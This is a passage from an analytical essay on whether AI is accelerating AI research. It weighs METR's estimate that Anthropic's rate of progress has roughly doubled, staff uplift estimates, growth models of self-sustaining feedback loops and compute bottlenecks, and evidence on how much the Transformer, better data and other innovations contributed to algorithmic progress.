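METR also tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The doubling time was once seven months, so growth has risen from a little over threefold a year to about tenfold.

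This trend does not clearly show Anthropic speeding up when AECI does. In March 2025, midway between the releases of its four-minute and twelve-hour models, Anthropic had a model that could do tasks of about an hour and a half. Its time horizon therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to settle whether progress sped up, and the last came out less than halfway through the year in which METR found the acceleration.

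### More code and higher estimates

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a Cobb-Douglas function to estimate how much the extra code increased research output (Kwa, 2026). This is a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. Here research output is proportional to (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β), where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and only the amount of code changes, eight times the code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula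 assumes.

The estimated uplift changes more if the new code is worth less. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from an early-2025 trial, the uplift falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa settled on about 2.5, counting only help from coding agents.

Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated an average speedup of about twelvefold, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse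 answer options.

AI can also increase the speed of people's work more than its value. In its own survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of 3 times, but a gain in the value of work of only 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa gives examples of code METR staff would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

Controlled trials would be better evidence. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Such trials have since become hard to run. In a later study, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI, so the study missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most.

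OpenAI describes a similar change in its own work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than these activities, since research has many other possible bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities. In a November sequel subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI added its own version of the ECI to its measures of code, experiments and agent use.

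### From overall speed to uplift

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would be making what used to be three years of algorithmic progress every year.

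Researchers need both labour and experimental compute to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute stays on its old path, tripling the rate requires nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is two to three times its old rate, which would require four to nine times the labour. These ranges allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

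Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and compute used to grow quickly enough to offset this, but the pace of hiring has not doubled. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate, and Cotra thinks the uplift needed by now may be about tenfold. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in every calendar day, which is different from having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

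The index gives some support to the starting figures. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that AECI now rises about 29 points a year, which implies that it rose about 15 a year before. On the ECI, 15 points correspond to about ten times the compute. If AECI has the same scale, annual growth in effective compute went from about tenfold to about 85-fold, close to the 9 and 81 in the example.

The later steps are much less certain because they magnify any error in the first. Under the same assumptions, an overall acceleration of 1.4 requires only about 3.2 times the labour, and METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.4 to 23. The similarity between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the twelvefold estimate from the Slack polls is therefore weak confirmation.

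The estimate also assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old path. If Anthropic tripled experimental compute along with labour, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it might have, three times the labour would be enough. The estimate depends on the square-root formula too. If labour and experimental compute were hard to substitute for each other, extra labour might never be enough. For example, if progress followed their harmonic mean, even unlimited labour could at most double the rate of progress while compute stayed fixed, so the tripling in Cotra's example would be impossible.

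Kwa's figures for code are also too low to support Cotra's argument. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa's simplest formula converts these increases into uplifts of about 1.6 and 2.8. Running Cotra's steps in reverse converts those uplifts into overall accelerations of about 1.13 and 1.34. So either AI was helping a great deal with work other than coding, or something besides AI caused much of the acceleration. METR's own view supports the second explanation for late 2025.

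Kwa estimates that doubling research output takes about 3.5 times as much labour, using weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed. Cotra's figure is higher, mainly because it is for doubling the growth of capability as a whole while training compute keeps growing at its old pace.

Greenblatt had doubted uplifts much smaller than Cotra's. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defined a fourfold uplift as help that Anthropic would give up only if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

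### Anthropic's threshold

A doubling matters for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
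- The change is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic stated in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was warning investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

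Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but both conditions are open to dispute. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so its fastest sustained rate may have been higher than the average METR used as a baseline. And if extra experimental compute caused much of the speedup, the second condition is in doubt.

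### What a doubled rate leaves open

Even an undisputed doubling would be evidence only about speed. AECI combines benchmarks of well-specified tasks, and its scores should rise faster whether automated research is refining the Transformer or replacing it. The published graph also plots scores against dates. Researchers would need to plot them against training compute to see whether each tenfold increase in compute now adds more capability than it used to, which is one test for a new class.

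In an interview that Brinsa recounts, an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to leave many ideas untested because writing the code for each could take a day or two. With AI, the researcher said, they test far more. AECI's pace could double whether those extra experiments include a design that nobody would otherwise have tested or are all adjustments to existing models.

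## When would a faster loop keep accelerating, and when would it stall?

If the rate of AI progress doubles, it could keep rising for a long time or level off at the faster pace, depending on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a series of growth models that express the condition for continued acceleration in terms of a few numbers, some of which researchers can already estimate.

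This analysis uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers make discoveries come 0.6% faster, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.6. When one effect feeds into another, their elasticities multiply. For example, if 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3%, then 1% more algorithmic efficiency speeds up research by 0.6%.

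### The Jones model and the core loop

The simplest model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ the amount by which it improves each year. Ȧ depends on the number of researchers, L, and on A itself, because past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. A common form is Ȧ = L^λ × A^φ, where λ and φ are the elasticities of Ȧ with respect to L and A.

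Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed and φ is 0.5. When A has quadrupled, the yearly improvements have only doubled in size, so A's growth rate, which is the yearly improvement relative to A, has halved. If φ is 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth keeps speeding up without more researchers only if φ is greater than 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more researchers just to keep growing steadily.

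AI adds another route from A to Ȧ. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine capability, C, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the elasticity of C to A multiplied by the elasticity of Ȧ to C, and acceleration sustains itself when

φ + (strength of the core loop) > 1.

If φ is 0.4, a core loop of 0.4 gives a total of 0.8, and progress slows once staff and training compute stop growing. A core loop of 0.7 gives a total of 1.1, and progress speeds up even if both stay fixed. A laboratory could reach 1.1 while people still did part of the research. The total could later fall back below that level, because the elasticities change as AI improves and as inputs such as data or chips run short.

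### Estimating the strength of the loop

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three numbers whose product must exceed one.

The return to research is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Economists usually infer it from historical data. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the conventional model predicts an explosion once AI can do the research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithm quality and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

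Whether a faster loop accelerates or stalls also depends on how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 ECI points, which makes this elasticity about 6.5 in the model's units.

The remaining number, e, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition becomes 1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e must be greater than about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

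There is almost no direct evidence on e, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview, which, spread over those 16 points, is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%. The match is loose because the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8 and the uplift is for Mythos Preview, but even this figure, which is probably too high, is below 15%.

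The result is sensitive to its inputs, though. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all methods, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. A smaller uplift makes acceleration less likely. Kwa's figure of 2.5 gives only about 6% per point, and total research effort would gain even less, since labour is only part of it.

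The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the uplift went from twofold to fourfold over the last four of those 16 points, each of those four raised it by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think e has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

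Another way to estimate e is from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI to do research reflects how much the AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by 0.15 to 0.3, their estimate of how far improving the AI can substitute for running more copies of it. Even at 0.3, running AI would have to take up about half of the research budget for e to reach 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

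### Why a weak loop can still double the rate of progress

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. With the return to research at 1, a gain of 9% per point gives a loop strength of 0.09 × 6.5, a little under 0.6. With a simpler figure of 0.5, every unit of progress from additional people or chips produces another half unit through AI's help with research, which produces another quarter, and so on. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, so if staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, effective compute will eventually grow twice as fast as it would have without the loop. At a little under 0.6, it will grow between two and two and a half times as fast.

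METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is therefore consistent with a loop below the threshold. But a loop above the threshold could produce the same doubling before accelerating further. We could tell them apart if the outside inputs stopped growing, because growth would then gradually fade below the threshold and continue to speed up above it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold using a ratio like the reproduction number in epidemiology. The ratio is how much an improvement adds to later research, relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small gain grows over successive rounds of development. Adding compute or researchers speeds up progress, but it also uses up ideas sooner, so in the basic model the ratio doesn't change. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary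 nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

A loop above the threshold may still be slow, because an improvement has to be built into a finished successor before it can help with the next round. If the ratio is 1.2 and a round takes six months, a small extra gain needs almost two years to double, however much research the company does in between. Someone looking only at benchmark scores could easily mistake this for ordinary progress.

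Burtsev also shows that measurements at a single company could miss a self-amplifying loop. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and the improvements each picks up from the other add 0.4. Neither company would accelerate alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. Papers, shared software and staff who change jobs can carry improvements between companies.

### Better AI researchers and more of them

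Most growth models measure research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly for the loop to keep accelerating. If AI only does more work per unit of compute, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI only learns to do more of the tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

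Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. On this estimate, the automated share of tasks is growing more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The cost of AI labour is the tighter constraint. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

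Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate at which AI gets cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

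The reassuring figure for research tasks is based on the assumption that only length makes a task harder. Deciding which experiment to run might take a good researcher ten minutes, yet an AI that can write code unaided for a day may still choose badly. If research taste doesn't improve along with the time horizon, the need for human judgment could slow the loop for much longer than Tadepalli estimates.

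### Speeding up without broadening

Even a loop that passes the threshold may improve only some AI capabilities, or improve them only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

AI might speed up one component of model training and leave another untouched. Suppose training involves two processes whose compute costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost, overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2, where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second process a hundred times as efficient, A almost doubles to 0.99, but another hundredfold gain in the same process would add only about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A component can also reach its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast.

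They too expect AI to help most where results are easy to check and least with designing architectures. Tuning could then advance quickly until the architecture limited further gains.

A METR test from July 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, fits this picture. AI agents tried to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' improvements cost less at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run, so another run or a newer model might go further.

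In a narrow acceleration, by contrast, algorithms as a whole keep improving faster and faster, but broad capability, which the core loop doesn't need, lags. To find out whether broad capability also accelerates, Cunningham and colleagues add another term to the condition. It measures whether each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency still raises broad capability as much as it used to. If it does, the term is zero, and broad capability accelerates along with the algorithms. If each gain raises it less and less, the term is negative.

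Suppose the loop adds up to 1.3 and the extra term is −0.5. Once algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing twice as fast as before (10^0.3 ≈ 2), but each further 1% raises broad capability by only about a third as much as it did at the start (10^−0.5 ≈ 0.32). Broad capability is therefore growing at about 63% of its earlier rate, even though people measuring algorithms see a sharp acceleration.

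Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while many practical abilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. They admit that the distinction between narrow and broad is too simple, since progress in easily checked fields such as mathematics may also help with messier work.

Better algorithms may also need more compute before they are useful. The researchers illustrate this with an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. With T at 10 and A at 5, capability is 50. Raising A to 10 doubles capability to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If it later doubles its training compute to 20, capability jumps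 to 400. In this case, an automated laboratory could develop excellent algorithms but gain little capability from them until new chips arrived.

Some measurements suggest that past progress has favoured large training runs. But that may be because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer would have little reason to look for algorithms it could neither run nor test. If AI had to improve itself on a fixed supply of chips, it might find methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories with little compute already try to do. The past bias towards large scale might then be of little use for predicting how an automated laboratory would progress.

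### Whether experiments need more chips

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration that comes from better algorithms, without additional chips. The main objection is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need compute. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How serious this is depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift from labour to compute when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can keep raising output. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of research. With that cap, an explosion would require φ to be greater than 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers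 would have been enough to cause one, which few people believe.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. When they counted compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour an excellent substitute for compute. It was −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute could support. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

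The answers differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. The data can't show which measure is right, because they cover only 27 company-years and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption, which holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, could make their second estimate badly wrong.

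Continued acceleration therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson says a key question in the debate is whether the most important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, abundant AI labour can get much more out of a fixed supply of chips. More labour won't help much with improvements that show their value only at large scale.

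The most detailed reply to the objection is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with the limits on acceleration that standard economic estimates imply. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and labour and compute had equal weight, unlimited labour could make software progress only about six times faster. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times.

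Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research. With unlimited labour, a laboratory could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software, while a washing machine factory has no comparable options. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

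Better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays fixed because the frontier moves too. Forethought replies that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but a weaker one against a milder version, because the number of researchers and total compute grew enormously over the same period and could have made up for the loss.

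Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. It concludes that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. It also concludes that the exact elasticity makes little difference until AI labour far exceeds the human contribution. But on Forethought's formula, the difference appears fairly early. With ten times the labour, research runs 2.8 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast at 1. With a thousand times the labour, it runs 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

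Even with no ceiling, compute can stop the loop from sustaining itself. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, which gives the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa and Cotra used. In that formula, the benefit of more labour depends on labour's weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a case where compute has a weight of about two thirds, so doubling the labour raises research effort by only 26%. This cuts the return to research about threefold, to below the threshold of 1. According to Tadepalli, the central estimates in the literature run from about 0.8 to 4, so a cut of that size would put most of them below the threshold unless they already allow for compute.

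But the supply of chips doesn't have to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

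That answer is most convincing where the bottleneck is work that people still do. A training run needs chips however much of the research is automated, so money matters more when the bottleneck is compute. AI companies already use their revenue, and investors' expectations of future revenue, to buy compute. But Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop, because somebody has to build the chips, data centres and power supply. So shortages of compute are a much stronger argument against an explosion that takes months than against one that takes six years.

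### Where a new kind of ability would come from

All these models describe how fast AI moves along a predefined scale. Most of them measure capability as a single number. The version with narrow and broad capabilities uses two numbers, and Tadepalli's uses a share of research tasks from a fixed list. To represent a system that learned in a new way, a modeler would have to change the model's parameters by hand.

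In Burtsev's model, progress within a research paradigm approaches a limit, and near that limit improvements no longer amplify one another, however strong the loop was earlier. A major new architecture could raise the limit. But the equations take the limit as given, so they can't predict whether the loop would find that architecture before it stalled.

Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will make steady progress on benchmarks but be less effective at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar environments. But they allow that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores could happen to find an algorithm that learns from few examples and retains what it learns. In their equations, each gain in algorithmic efficiency would then suddenly increase broad capability much more than before.

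For that to happen, the algorithm would have to raise the score on a test that the system had the resources to run. A loop well below the threshold might still find the algorithm through a lucky experiment, and a much faster loop might never try it.

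## Do new AI capabilities come from rare ideas or from many small improvements?

If past AI abilities came from thousands of small improvements, an automated laboratory that only makes small improvements faster should also reach new abilities. If those abilities depended on a few unusual ideas, the laboratory might get very good at refining existing models and still miss the next kind of ability. The history of language models offers some evidence, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how much each innovation contributed.

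Anthropic emphasises the small improvements. Favaro and Clark write that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart", citing the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only some of their weights for each piece of text. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. Favaro and Clark conclude that AI can automate much of what advances the frontier, and that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste. However, if more compute and data can't produce the judgement of a great researcher, progress might stall until someone finds a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the Transformer. They consider this unlikely because no capability they can measure has started to level off.

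This argument is mostly about how researchers spend their time, which may not reflect where the gains come from. Researchers could spend 99% of their time on small fixes even if most of the field's progress came from one idea.

### How much each innovation contributed

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced the estimate that most later work starts from. It fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), or fell almost threefold a year. Switching to the Transformer was equivalent to using about seven times as much compute. This was nearly two years of ordinary progress and about 20% of the total gain. (Gains from different methods multiply, so researchers calculate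 these shares from logarithms.) On these figures, the Transformer was a major advance, but most of the progress came from other sources.

A statistical trend can't show which innovations mattered, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested them one at a time. They trained a small modern Transformer, swapped a single component for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. A better way of encoding word positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and a newer training algorithm by 1.67. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

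Even these modest figures overstate the total gain. Judging by their individual figures, reversing four of the changes together should have made a Transformer need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part has improved.

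The results were very different when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. On their fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. If those curves hold at the scale of 2023 training runs, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, which accounts for 72% of all the progress they could explain.

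Another 16% comes from correcting a rule about how much data to train on. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. By 2023, the correction helped as much as multiplying compute by about 3.7. The remaining 12% comes from everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted, including mixture-of-experts models.

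Progress therefore depends heavily on the size of the model. Their main estimate for the frontier is a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Rough allowances for better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces would raise this to about 16,000-fold, or 2.4-fold a year, which is close to the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues cite. For small models, the same calculation gives only about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year.

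Most of the small changes shifted the line relating compute to prediction error without changing its slope, but the Transformer made the line steeper than it was for the LSTM. The Transformer therefore passes the slope test for a new capability class relative to the LSTM. The ECI trend could not have shown this because it starts in 2022, when every frontier model was already a Transformer.

However, the 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the scaling tests, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from about 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two big changes would still account for most of the progress throughout that range. Nobody has spent years learning to train very large LSTMs, and better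 tuning might have narrowed their gap with Transformers.

The two studies' estimates of the Transformer's share of the gain, 20% and 72%, may differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that it reduced prediction error by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grew as developers built larger models, they would have attributed that growth to the passage of time. They also tried versions in which the slopes could change, and some fitted the data about as well, so historical records alone can't show whether the advantage grew with scale. The controlled experiments are better evidence on this point, despite their small scale.

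The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get bigger every year but never change in design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

### Better data

Neither study provides much evidence about training data, which many researchers consider the main source of recent progress. Millidge argues for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's training data, which was full of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.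 The essay is based on experience and contains no measurements, but it proposes measuring the effect by training old and new designs on both old and new data and comparing the results.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At their largest compute budget, the improvement in data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The 2025 recipe and 2025 data together were equivalent to only about a 15-fold increase, so the two gains overlapped a great deal. Every recipe was a version of the Transformer, so the experiment shows only what drove progress after the biggest change in architecture.

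Better data may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training data carefully, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the data helped less and less as compute grew, until no filtering worked best. Also, most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection.

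Progress in data should be unusually easy to automate. As Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han, many past improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. This supports the view that many small improvements can add up to large advances in AI. But Millidge was less optimistic about new kinds of ability, concluding that if companies have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models probably still lack the general ability to learn that people have.

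Estimates of overall progress have risen since 2024, partly because they now include post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

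Ho finds such rates hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between two fairly similar Transformers. Ho thinks that better data and a few innovations whose advantage grows with scale explain much of this, but isn't sure they can account for a gain that large.

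Some of the measured gain also comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but somebody has to build the larger model first. High estimates of this kind, including MIRI's, mostly measure how quickly others can catch up with the frontier, so they are weak evidence about how quickly frontier developers could produce new capabilities.

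### Would an automated search have found the Transformer?

Researchers were already automating network design when the Transformer appeared. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to propose designs for another. For language, the system searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word in turn. It could test up to 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells, and it found one that beat the best published result on a standard test by almost 3.6 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

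All of these candidates were recurrent cells, so the search could not have produced a Transformer however long it ran. Speeding up the search did not remove this limit. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) cut the computation required more than a thousandfold and found a better cell in about ten hours on one graphics card. The Transformer had been public for months by then, but the candidates were still recurrent cells. The same was true of the language experiments in *DARTS* (2018), which built cells from a short list of standard functions.

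In this case, making the search a thousand times more efficient only produced better recurrent networks sooner, because people had restricted what the system could try. An AI agent in 2026 can write any program, so it doesn't face the same restriction, even if it usually proposes small changes.

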